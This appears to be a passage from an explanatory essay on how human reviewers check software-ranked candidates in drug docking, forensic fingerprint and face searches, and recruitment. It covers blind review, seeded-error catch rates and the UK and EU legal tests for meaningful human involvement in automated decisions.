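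*Filtering and Hit Picking*, a docking laboratory's instructions to its chemists, shows how such questions become rules. Software first removes any molecule that has a hydrogen-bond donor without a partner, more than five unpaired acceptors, or a similarity above 0.35 (out of 1) to a molecule already known to work. The chemist then inspects the remaining molecules by eye, and the instructions suggest avoiding certain chemical groups, including nitro groups and azides. Before ordering, the chemist drops molecules that cost more than about $120 to $140 and rechecks the written structures.

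Only some of these rejections correct an error in the ranking. A molecule that resembles a known drug or costs $200 may still bind very well. Chemists should therefore record why they rejected each molecule, or the laboratory won't know whether they are catching bad predictions or just keeping to the budget.

Reviewers should also set their limits before they see the candidates. The same instructions list several limits for strain, including 7 units for the whole molecule and 2.5 for any one bond, or 6.5 and 1.8. A reviewer who chooses between these after looking at a molecule can justify either accepting or rejecting it.

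In a face search, the reviewer should start with the search picture alone and note which features it shows clearly. Stewart and Kukucka point out that search pictures in criminal cases are often blurry or badly lit, or show only part of the face. It is essential to check where the candidate was on the day of the crime, but someone other than the reviewer should do it, because an alibi or the lack of one could sway the comparison.

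An error that affects many candidates is easier to find by counting the features they share than by inspecting them one at a time. Suppose 40 of 100 listed molecules contain a chemical group that occurs in only 2% of the library. The group may really help molecules bind, or the program may score it too highly. A chemist who notices the pattern can test a few of the 40 before paying for the rest.

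### Judging the evidence before seeing the answer

Forensic scientists have developed a procedure to stop a suspect's sample from influencing how they read the evidence. *Sequential Unmasking*, a 2008 letter about DNA, proposed that examiners analyze and document the crime-scene evidence before they see the suspect's sample. They could then revise their analysis freely, provided they documented the changes.

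Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, considered this too permissive, because documenting a biased change doesn't make it less biased. Their version, linear sequential unmasking, also requires examiners to record how confident they are in each part of the first analysis, and it limits later changes. Examiners might be allowed only a certain number of changes, or be allowed to add features but not remove any. Alternatively, the limits could depend on confidence, so an examiner could revise a tentative judgement fairly freely, but changing a confident one would trigger a blind review by someone else.

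The rule that allows additions but not removals would have done little to prevent the Mayfield error, in which examiners added features to the mark after seeing the suspect's print. *Biased and Biasing* reports that the FBI laboratory did move toward a linear procedure afterwards, partly in response to the official investigation.

Gibb and Riemen describe how the Dutch national police set up their fingerprint software to show the database print only after the examiner has finished and locked an analysis of the crime-scene print. In this analysis, the examiner marks features in green, yellow or red, from most to least confident. If the database print then helps the examiner notice another feature in the crime-scene print, the examiner adds it in blue. Anyone checking the case can see how much of the match depends on blue features. A laboratory could go further and require a match to meet its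 standard without counting them.

An expanded version of the method covers other kinds of information, and CSAFE's *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025) describes a tool for using it in casework. Examiners start with the evidence itself and leave out anything irrelevant to their task. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains that they should then look first at whatever other information is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. A handwriting expert, for example, studies the disputed document before seeing the suspect's handwriting.

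The same approach works for a ranked list:

1. Before opening the list, the reviewer writes down what a good candidate must show and what would rule one out.
2. The reviewer examines each candidate's raw evidence without its score or rank, then records a verdict and a level of confidence.
3. The software locks the verdict and reveals the score and rank.
4. The reviewer may change the verdict, but has to give a reason and keep the original on file.

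If a laboratory keeps both verdicts and later tests the molecules, it can also see whether the changes chemists made after seeing the score corrected more errors than they introduced.

### Hiding scores and shuffling lists

The Dutch police remove names from the candidate list but still show each candidate's score. Gibb and Riemen report that the police were considering removing the scores and shuffling the list, because rank and score can influence examiners, but they say the idea needs more research. Stewart and Kukucka write that some examiners have advocated the change.

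Examiners may take longer to find a match on a shuffled list. If 95% of the true matches that a search finds are ranked first, an examiner who reads in order usually reaches the match immediately. On a shuffled list of 15, the examiner would compare eight prints on average, including the true match, to reach it. Shuffling adds no comparisons if examiners have to read the whole list anyway, which they should do to notice a better match further down.

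Hiding the score permanently would also deprive examiners of good evidence. In the FBI laboratory's tests of its own search software, the best sign that the first candidate was the true source was its lead over the second (Tom, Knorr and Davis, 2022, *Next Generation Identification system*). When the lead was at least 1,200 points, the first candidate was the true source in 99.3% of trials. The figure could be lower in casework if more searches there have no true source in the database, but a lead that large would still be strong evidence. Dvornychenko and Quinn, in *Exploring the Methodology and Utility of Standardized Latent Fingerprint Matcher Scoring*, also expect a standard score to help shorten candidate lists and reduce examiners' workload.

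The score keeps most of its value if it is used only after the examiner has reached a verdict. The examiner judges a shuffled list without scores, and the software then compares the verdict with the ranking. If the examiner rejected a top-ranked candidate that led by more than 1,200 points, a second examiner reviews the pair. The second examiner shouldn't know why the pair is being reviewed again, and should also receive some pairs on which the first examiner and the software agreed. Otherwise, examiners will soon learn that a second review means the first examiner may have missed a match.

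Chemists who review docking results probably lose less by not seeing scores, since every molecule on their list scored extremely well. They do need to see each molecule's predicted position, and they can judge whether it makes sense without the score. But the position comes from the same program as the score, so they can't confirm from the picture that the molecule really sits there.

### Experiments on judging first

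*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) randomly assigned 240 student teachers in China to three groups to test whether the order of judgment and AI advice matters. One group judged each classroom scenario before seeing an AI recommendation, another saw the recommendation first, and the third had no AI. Participants chose a teaching plan and a reason for it, and an answer counted as correct only if both agreed with an expert panel. Half of the 12 recommendations were right and half were misleading.

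| AI recommendation | Correct when they judged first | Correct when they saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Right | 65.2% | 66.2% |

Judging before seeing the recommendation helped a lot when the recommendation was misleading. People who judged first copied both the wrong plan and the wrong reason in 26% of those cases, compared with 47% for people who saw the recommendation first. When the recommendation was right, the difference was one point, which could easily be due to chance.

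Taken at face value, these figures mean that judging first improves overall accuracy whenever more than about 6% of recommendations are wrong. But that threshold depends heavily on the one-point loss when recommendations are right, which the experiment measured imprecisely. The true effect in those cases could plausibly be anything from a loss of about 12 points to a gain of about 3. With a 12-point loss, judging first would improve overall accuracy only if more than 40% of recommendations were wrong. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether judging first improves the final answers when the system is very accurate.

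The participants were also students choosing from fixed options, and they saw far more wrong recommendations than most systems would produce. On the other hand, judging first had an advantage even though only the group that saw the AI's recommendations first got the extra help of a prompt to reread each scenario before giving a final answer.

### Reasons, warnings and explanations

Many organisations require reviewers to justify their decisions in writing, but Yan's experiment suggests that this isn't enough by itself. Every participant had to select a reason, and those who saw misleading advice first still copied both its plan and its reason almost half the time. However, selecting a reason takes less thought than writing one, and without a comparison group that gave no reasons, the experiment can't show how much the requirement helped.

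The requirement should at least apply equally to approvals and rejections. When Beck and colleagues made people do extra work only if they rejected a figure, people rejected fewer figures. A form that requires a paragraph to reject a candidate but only a click to approve one creates the same incentive. A good form also requires a detail that the reviewer can get only from the evidence, such as which atom fills the gap in the binding site, rather than a general statement that the candidate looks suitable.

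Warnings are easier to add, but the evidence for them is weaker. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in which people classified fictional tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common. An AI system gave advice on 60 samples and was wrong about 10 of them, all with the same 60–40 split. The table shows how often people misclassified those 10.

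| Experiment | No warning | Warning | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: "20% of the recommendations are wrong" | 29% | 13% | – |
| 2: AI "can also be biased" and make errors | About 30% | 17% | – |
| 3: The same general warning | 35% | 32% | 4% |

Experiment 3 was a planned repeat of experiment 2, but this time the warning barely helped people while they were using the AI. It may have helped after the AI was switched off. People who had received the warning then misclassified 15% of the same kind of sample, compared with 24% for people who had used the AI without the warning and 6% for people who had never used it. But the difference between 15% and 24% could have been due to chance.

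In the first experiment, another group read that 80% of the recommendations were correct, which is the same information, and got 20% of the samples wrong. That error rate was between those of the other two groups, but the experiment was too small to show that one wording works better than the other.

The participants' own estimates help explain why warnings have limited value. In the third experiment, over 80% of people without a warning said they had noticed errors, and their estimates of the error rate averaged about 19%, close to the true 17%. Yet they still followed the system in about a third of the cases where it was wrong. Besides a warning that some answers are wrong, reviewers need a way to tell which ones.

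Vicente and Matute describe the evidence on explaining the AI's reasoning to reviewers as mixed. Some studies have found that explanations reduce overreliance on AI, and others that they increase it. The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations had no significant effect on how well people and AI perform together. An explanation can help if it directs the reviewer to something they can check, such as the exact contact that gave a molecule its high score. If it only gives a plausible argument for the score, the reviewer has no new evidence but may still become more confident.

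### Adding an independent reviewer

A second reviewer helps only by catching what the first one missed. Suppose each reviewer, working alone, misses 20% of the bad candidates. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss 4% (0.2 × 0.2). But if the second reviewer catches only 30% of what the first missed, 14% (0.2 × 0.7) will get through. The organisation pays for twice as many readings in either case.

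A team can test whether two reviewers tend to miss the same errors by giving both the same set of known errors. If each misses 12 out of 60 and their misses are independent, only two or three should be missed by both. If both miss the same eight or nine, the second review is adding little, and a reviewer with different training or evidence would probably be more useful than a third of the same kind.

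The second reviewer can also reject good candidates. If either reviewer can reject a candidate alone, and each independently rejects 10% of the good ones by mistake, the pipeline will lose 19% of them. That loss may be acceptable before an arrest, but not when choosing among a handful of promising molecules.

The best-known evidence on independent review of fingerprints comes from Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011), in *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*. They gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each, including difficult non-matching pairs from searches of the FBI's database. In 4,083 comparisons of a usable mark with another person's print, the examiners made six false identifications (0.1%). No two examiners made the same error, and on five of the six pairs, a large majority of the other examiners correctly said that the prints didn't match. Ulery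 and colleagues conclude that blind verification would probably have caught all six errors.

Missed matches were much more common. Examiners wrongly excluded the true source in 7.5% of comparisons, and 85% of examiners did so at least once. A second examiner would have caught most of these errors, but nearly all examiners got some pairs wrong. On one pair, 15 of 18 examiners wrongly excluded the true source, and none of the other three identified it.

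The six false identifications are too few to show that experts rarely make the same error. An average second examiner would have repeated the error 28% of the time on the harder of Koehler and Liu's close non-matches, even without knowing the first examiner's verdict.

In *Miami-Dade Research Study for the Reliability of the ACE-V Process*, Pacheco, Cerchiai and Stoiloff (2014) studied examinations with and without verification. The National Institute of Justice's *How Reliable Are Latent Fingerprint Examiners?* gives the error rates after independent review as 0% for false identifications and 3% for missed ones.

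A small laboratory without a second expert could ask the first one to re-examine the case later. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, retested 72 examiners after about seven months. The examiners repeated around 90% of their decisions overall, but only 30% of their wrongful exclusions and none of their four false identifications. A delay of a few days might work less well, because the examiner could remember the case.

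A second review is much less useful when the reviewer knows the first verdict. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) describes a European study of firearms examiners, who compare bullets and cartridge cases to judge whether they came from the same gun. The odds that the second examiner disagreed were five times higher when they didn't know the first examiner's conclusion. For example, if informed examiners disagreed in 2% of cases, blind ones would disagree in about 9%. The effect was larger when the first examiner had a higher professional status. These were real cases without known answers, so the study doesn't show how many of the extra disagreements corrected an error.

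A verifier can infer the first examiner's verdict even if the form omits it. Laboratory guidelines at the time of the 2011 fingerprint study required verification only for identifications. In a laboratory that verifies only those, a verifier who receives a case knows that a colleague has declared a match. Verifiers therefore need a mixture of identifications, exclusions and inconclusive cases, as Ulery and colleagues point out.

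The Dutch procedure may not hide from examiners that someone has already reported a possible match. Two examiners work separately and can't see each other's files, and if they disagree, three more examine the mark. But according to Gibb and Riemen, marks enter the queue for a full examination after someone has reported a possible match. An examiner who knows this can infer that there was a report, unless the police also put marks with no reported match in the queue.

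### Planting known errors

Many organisations count how often reviewers override the software, but this doesn't show whether they override it in the right cases. Suppose a list of 100 candidates contains 20 bad ones. One reviewer rejects 10 of the bad candidates, and another rejects 10 candidates at random. Both have an override rate of 10%, but the first catches 50% of the bad candidates, while the second catches about 10% and rejects about eight good ones. Setting an override target would be even worse, because a reviewer can meet it without reading anything.

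A more direct measure is the share of seeded errors that reviewers catch. If they catch 45 of 60, the catch rate is 75%. To calculate the 95% confidence interval, let c be the measured rate, n the number of seeded errors, and z = 1.96:

interval = [c + z²/2n ± z√(c(1 − c)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

This gives about 63% to 84%. If six reviewers share the 60 errors equally, each sees only 10, and a reviewer who catches 8 could have a true catch rate anywhere from 49% to 94%. Sixty errors are therefore enough to roughly estimate the catch rate of the whole checkpoint, but not to rank individual reviewers.

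The choice of seeded errors matters as much as their number. Reviewers who catch 29 of 30 easy errors and 16 of 30 hard ones score 75% overall but miss nearly half the hard ones. The best seeded errors are real candidates that once scored well and later proved bad, such as docking artifacts that failed in the laboratory or close non-matches from solved cases. They should be as hard to spot as the ranking's real mistakes, including those that nobody noticed at the time.

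Commercial tests of firearms examiners show that easy items can be misleading. Scurich and Albright report that these tests normally have error rates of 1% or less, and that the president of a leading test provider has acknowledged commercial pressure to make tests easier. In a 2023 test, examiners compared four bullets with samples from a known gun, which had fired none of the four. Only 0.4% of examiners wrongly matched the bullet from a completely different type of gun, but the rate for the other three bullets was 19%.

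That test also shows why the scoring rule needs to be clear in advance. For the three harder bullets, 32% of answers were correct eliminations and 48% were "inconclusive". The catch rate is 81% if "inconclusive" counts as catching the error, but 32% if it doesn't. Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, makes a similar point about a handwriting study, where leaving out inconclusive answers raises the false positive rate from 3.1% to 3.6%. At a checkpoint, it is sensible to score a verdict by what happens to the candidate. An inconclusive verdict that stops the candidate prevents the harm, but the organisation should report these cases separately because the same caution may also be stopping good candidates.

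Reviewers shouldn't know which candidates are seeds or when to expect them. Some examiners in the 2023 firearms test assumed that at least one bullet had to match, so a good test sometimes has no right candidate. In a face search, the organiser can also add photos of people who can't be the culprit. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* describes a similar "evidence line-up", in which examiners must find the right sample among known wrong ones. If an examiner picks a known wrong one, the organiser can tell immediately that it is an error.

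Secret tests are possible in real work. The CSAFE fingerprint results, in which examiners made no false identifications, came from a blind quality-control programme. But Ulery and colleagues warn that planting tests may be impractical when a laboratory handles physical evidence and has to document everyone who touches it. Someone other than the reviewer also has to keep a list of the planted tests and remove them before the next stage.

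Seeding changes the task slightly, because it makes errors more common. Adding 60 bad candidates to a list of 1,000 that already contains 20 raises the share of bad ones from 2% to 7.5%. Reviewers may become more willing to reject, which would make their measured catch rate higher than it would be without the seeds. Spreading the seeds over a longer period reduces this problem. An organisation can also seed permanently, so that the measured rate reflects how people normally work. The seeds should include some known good candidates too, since a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every seeded error.

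### Sampling what the software threw away

Planting known errors in the list measures how well the reviewer catches bad items the machine accepted, but not how many good items the machine left out. To estimate that, someone has to check a random sample of the rejected items.

If a sample of 300 contains no good items, the pile could still contain some. When a share g of a large pile is good, the chance of finding none in n random draws is (1 − g)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on g of about 3/n, which is 1% for a sample of 300. A pile of 9,000 could therefore contain up to 90 good items.

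Lawyers use the same check when software helps them find documents they must hand over in a lawsuit. The software ranks the documents by likely relevance, and at some point the lawyers stop reading. They then read a random sample of the remaining documents. The share of relevant documents in that sample is called the elusion rate.

A search can miss most of the good items even when the elusion rate, the share of discarded items that are good, is low. Suppose reviewers check a random sample of 300 items from a discard pile of 9,000 and find no good ones. They can be 95% sure that the pile contains at most about 90 good items. If the review found 210 good items, the search found at least about 70% of the total. If the review found only 10, the search may have found as few as 10%. When good items are rare, ruling out a serious loss takes a much larger sample. To be 95% sure that the pile contains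 fewer than 10 good items, reviewers would have to check about 2,300 items and find no good ones.

The calculation also assumes that the person checking the sample recognises every good item. If they recognise only 80%, the upper limit rises from 1% to about 1.25%. The easiest way to check the sample fairly is to mix it into the candidate list and hide the scores and ranks. The reviewer then applies the same standard to both, and can't assume that the software ranked every item on the list highly.

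Reviewers can check discarded documents by reading them, but a chemist can't tell by looking whether a discarded molecule would bind. Making and testing 300 of them at $1,000 each would cost $300,000. A cheaper check is to add known binders to the library before the search and see how many reach the list, although these may be unusually easy to find if they resemble the molecules that the program's developers used. A fingerprint laboratory can run a similar check by searching for marks whose sources it knows are in the database. An employer could interview a few randomly chosen applicants from below the cut-off, but would need to hire some of them to learn how well they do the job.

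### When results should stop the pipeline

Before measuring anything, an organisation should decide what result will stop the pipeline, because a disappointing result is easy to explain away when a deadline is near. The minimum catch rate follows from the costs of errors and reviews. In the earlier chemistry example, with a reviewer who passes 90% of the good molecules, the checkpoint pays for itself if the catch rate is above 20%. In the version with $20,000 of harm per bad candidate, the minimum is about 95%.

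With a measured interval of 63% to 84%, the chemists can continue, but the other pipeline should stop. If the minimum were 70%, it would fall inside the interval, and the organisation would need more seeded errors to decide. About 290 in total would narrow the interval to roughly five percentage points on either side of the estimate. Until then, the safer choice depends on whether wrongly continuing or wrongly stopping would do more harm.

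Regular monitoring needs a simpler rule. Suppose reviewers normally catch 75% of seeded errors and see 20 a month. An alarm set to go off at 11 or fewer catches would do so by chance about once every 25 months. If the true catch rate fell to 50%, the alarm would go off in about three out of four months. A higher threshold would detect the fall sooner but cause more false alarms.

The laboratory should stop the pipeline for some findings without waiting for statistics. If a chemist discovers that the program used the wrong form of the protein, every score on the list is suspect, including the scores of molecules reviewers have already approved. The laboratory should hold all the molecules, correct the input and run the ranking again. When a catch rate falls too low, the laboratory should also recheck everything reviewers have approved since the last satisfactory test, starting with the candidates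 closest to an expensive or irreversible step.

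## When a sign-off counts as a human decision in law

Under data protection law, the main question is whether a person made the decision at all. A low catch rate is a good reason to stop a pipeline, but it isn't by itself a violation. The law protects people, so it covers a recruiter's list of applicants but not a chemist's list of molecules.

Suppose software scores 1,000 job applicants. A recruiter reads the 50 highest-scoring applications and approves ten people for interview. If the recruiter read those applications properly, a person decided about those 50 applicants. It is less clear who decided about the other 950, who receive a rejection email although no one has opened their files.

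One way to find out whether the recruiter or the software decided a case is to change one of them at a time. A different recruiter might choose different people for the ten interviews, but the same 950 would still be rejected. With different software, some of those 950 would make the top 50. The score therefore decided all 950 cases without the recruiter's judgement.

In *Humanless Resources?*, a July 2026 investigation of two recruitment platforms, the campaign group Privacy International found that the same algorithm gave identical CVs different scores on different attempts. An applicant ranked 51st may have missed out only because of that variation.

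The employer can reply that people were in charge throughout. A manager chose the qualities the software looks for and how much each counts, and someone decided that reading 50 applications was enough. The recruiter could also have opened any of the other 950 files.

The first part of that reply works for simple rules. Many employers begin with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the country, and software rejects anyone who answers "no". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, explains in *Key findings* that this outcome isn't a "decision" in the legal sense, because the software only enforces a fixed rule and doesn't evaluate anyone.

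A score does involve an evaluation. The manager may have decided that adaptability matters, but the software assessed how adaptable each applicant was. The cut-off at 50 is a fixed rule too, but it is applied to those assessments.

The second part of the reply, that the recruiter could have looked further, is true of almost any process that involves a person. The option to look further doesn't change anyone's result if no one uses it.

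### What the ICO found among employers

In *Recruitment rewired*, published on 31 March 2026, the ICO concluded that many employers with automated recruitment were probably making solely automated decisions, without meaningful human involvement. It gathered evidence between March 2025 and January 2026 from more than 30 employers that agreed to talk to it.

According to the *Meaningful human involvement* chapter of the ICO's report, most of the employers disagreed. They saw their software as support for human decisions because hiring managers reviewed the scores on a dashboard and selected candidates by hand. But the ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates.

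The chapter illustrates this with a tool that labels each candidate red, amber or green. The manager can see every candidate's label and answers, and has been trained to review them all. In practice, the manager concentrates on the greens, reads some of the ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO considers the rejections of red candidates solely automated, even though a person clicked the button.

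That manager did more than the recruiter with 1,000 applicants, who never looked at 950 of them. The ICO also rejects the argument that a decision counts as human because people chose the criteria. They chose them long before the employer considered any particular applicant, so their choices couldn't directly alter a specific outcome.

One recruitment round can therefore contain both kinds of decision. A person may have carefully read a successful application, while software alone rejected another.

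The report is better evidence of how these processes work than of how common the problem is. The employers volunteered, and the ICO didn't audit them or give a number for "many". It also didn't look at whether anyone lost a job unfairly. The chapter cites a survey of 1,000 UK recruitment and HR professionals in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely, but the survey came from a company that sells background checks.

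### What the reviewer has to do

Human involvement is meaningful, in the ICO's view, if the person has the authority, discretion and competence to change a decision, and can exercise real influence over it before it takes effect. In its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM means automated decision-making, the ICO turns this into five criteria. The reviewer should:

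- assess the decision at a point when doing so can still affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should meet these criteria for every decision about a person. Spot checks aren't enough, because the unchecked decisions have no meaningful human involvement. The employer should also keep a record of what the reviewer did.

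The recruiter in the example may have had the authority and training to reverse any of the 950 rejections, but didn't assess those applicants' cases or consider their data. To fix this, someone would have to read all 950 applications before the rejections went out. That would take about eight hours at 30 seconds each, roughly the slowest average among the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment, or more than 47 hours at three minutes each. An employer in one of the ICO's examples has about 10,000 applications for 100 roles, which would take 500 hours to read at three minutes each.

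Having a person properly consider each applicant uses up most of the time the software was supposed to save. The ICO acknowledges this tension but lets employers either do that review or accept that the decision is automated and follow the rules for automated decisions.

### The UK rules since February 2026

Those rules have become easier to follow in the UK. Before 5 February 2026, an employer could make a solely automated decision with a significant effect on someone only if a contract made it necessary, the law authorised it or the person explicitly consented. On that date, section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced this near-ban with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law.

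Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying that test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate someone, as a suitability score does.

Solely automated decisions are now generally lawful if the employer provides safeguards. It must give the 950 rejected applicants information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits still apply to decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity.

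Whether the recruiter or the software decided therefore now determines what the employer owes the 950 rejected applicants, rather than whether it could reject them at all. An employer that wrongly thinks the recruiter decided is unlikely to tell applicants that they have these rights. The ICO found this pattern, although many of the employers did have ordinary procedures for challenging a rejection.

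The safeguards come after the decision, so, like any appeal, they help only applicants who suspect a mistake.

Police forces have similar rules. They can withhold the safeguards when necessary, for example to protect an investigation. They must then reconsider the decision, with meaningful human involvement, as soon as reasonably practicable.

The Act has a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process includes no "opportunity" for a person to accept, reject or influence them. The employer's argument that the recruiter could have opened any file would probably succeed under that wording. Parliament chose different words for employers, which supports the ICO's view that an unused opportunity isn't enough.

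The details could still change. The ICO's consultation on its draft guidance closed on 29 May 2026, and the law firm Edwin Coe expected a final version later in the year, followed by a statutory code of practice. Ministers can make regulations, with Parliament's approval, that define what does or doesn't count as meaningful human involvement. A court could also disagree with the five criteria, which are the regulator's interpretation of the Act.

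### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

The EU has kept the stricter rule. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. One of the regulation's examples is online recruitment "without any human intervention". The exceptions are the ones the UK used to have: necessity for a contract, legal authorisation and explicit consent.

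As with the UK rule, a signature isn't enough to avoid Article 22. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) quotes 2017 guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, which require human involvement to be more than "a token review". The guidelines accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need automated sifting to produce a shortlist, so the contract exception might cover some of the largest recruitment drives. It is less likely to cover 1,000 applications, which a small team could read in a week.

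The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, extended Article 22 further in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but wouldn't disclose which factors it used or how it weighted them. It said these were trade secrets and that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

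The Court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The judges also wanted to close the gap that would exist if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score to OQ, and the bank couldn't, because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates it.

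The SCHUFA ruling could apply to a company that scores applicants and sells the results to employers. If a low score nearly always leads to rejection, the score may already be a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, and the company would have to justify and explain it. A supplier that only runs software on the employer's instructions differs from SCHUFA, and the employer would normally remain responsible.

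How much reliance counts as drawing "strongly" is less clear. Verfassungsblog (2023), a website on constitutional law, points out that the Court relied on the German court's description of what banks do. The Court didn't set a percentage, and a refusal rate alone may not settle the matter, because a loan officer who studies each file carefully will also refuse most people with low scores if the scores are accurate. This hardly matters for the 950 applicants, since nobody used anything but the score, but it matters more for the 40 whose applications the recruiter read and rejected.

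The biggest recent penalty under Article 22 involved a simpler case. Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers they flagged for possible fraud or low ratings, and permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low, according to the European Data Protection Board's notice *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The Dutch regulator investigated after 171 French drivers complained about events between 2018 and 2022. Its deputy chair said a person should have reviewed the decisions first, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026).

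Uber has appealed. Because the regulator found that the decisions were fully automated, the case offers little guidance on how good a review has to be.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act addresses the quality of the review more directly. Its rules for "high-risk" systems cover software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that such a system may be high-risk even if it only assists a human reviewer, so the Act may still apply to an employer when a person makes the final decision.

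Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Employers that use these systems must assign oversight to competent people.

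Awareness is a modest requirement. Vicente and Matute's participants often followed wrong advice even when they knew that the AI made errors.

The Act goes further for remote biometric identification, such as picking a stranger out of camera footage by their face. Under Article 14, no one may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The article doesn't expressly require hiding the first person's verdict from the second, who might then follow it.

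Lawmakers who consider the two-person requirement disproportionate can also remove it for police, border, migration and asylum authorities, the bodies most likely to arrest or detain someone because of a false match.

None of this applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a delay is now law, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety laws. Many guides, including the one by Ropes & Gray, still give the original date because they were written when the delay was only a proposal.

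For the 950 applicants, the three sets of rules lead to different duties.

| Rules | Apply from | What the employer needs |
|---|---|---|
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | 5 February 2026 | A real review of each applicant, or the safeguards for automated decisions |
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | 25 May 2018 | A real review of each applicant, or one of the three exceptions with safeguards |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | 2 December 2027 | Software that people can oversee, and competent people to oversee it |

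### A review can be lawful and still miss the errors

None of these rules requires an employer to show that its reviewers catch mistakes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight. He argues that people mostly can't do what such policies expect of them, and that the policies make things worse by giving agencies a reason to adopt faulty software and making it easier to blame the people who oversee it. Green wants agencies to produce evidence that their proposed oversight works, and to submit it for public review, before they adopt an algorithm.

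The mammography experiment shows how a reviewer could meet the ICO's criteria and still reach the wrong decision. Even the most experienced radiologists were usually wrong when the suggestion was wrong, although they had the original images and could choose any category. A hospital could truthfully record that an expert had considered each case.

The UK rules also create an awkward incentive, because the safeguards for automated decisions no longer apply once a review counts as meaningful. If a conscientious but ineffective recruiter rejects an applicant, that applicant therefore loses the specific right to contest the decision, which the 950 would have. Other protections, such as discrimination law, still apply.

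For a sign-off to count as a human decision, the ICO says the reviewer must be active, trained and involved in every decision. It will judge employers by their managers' actions rather than their policies. It criticised employers for not consistently showing how they prevented managers from relying too heavily on scores, and it wants them to monitor results for bias. According to *Recruitment Rewired* (2026), a summary by the law firm Kingsley Napley, the ICO intends to write to organisations that are likely to be making automated decisions and to take enforcement action if they fail to respect candidates' rights.

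That addresses sign-offs given without a real review, and it puts the burden of proof on the employer. But most of the proof concerns the reviewer's conduct, so an employer could probably satisfy the ICO with training records, reading times and written reasons. Results from tests with seeded errors would be much better evidence that managers don't just follow the scores, but the draft criteria don't require such tests.

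A required catch rate would be hard to apply to hiring, where there is often no agreed right answer and no one learns how rejected applicants would have done. It would be more practical for face and fingerprint searches, because organisers can plant pairs whose true source they know. Green's proposal would therefore be easiest to adopt for these searches, where a false match can put someone in jail.

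Another reason to require a person, besides accuracy, is that a rejected applicant may want someone who can listen to an objection and answer for the result, even if that person is no more accurate than the software. Green's criticism is strongest when an organisation presents the reviewer as protection against the software's errors, because that is a factual claim the organisation could test.

In November 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) chose automated decisions in recruitment as the subject of its joint enforcement action for 2027. Participating regulators will focus on the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions and the right of access to information about them. In its announcement, the board didn't mention checking how many errors human reviewers catch.
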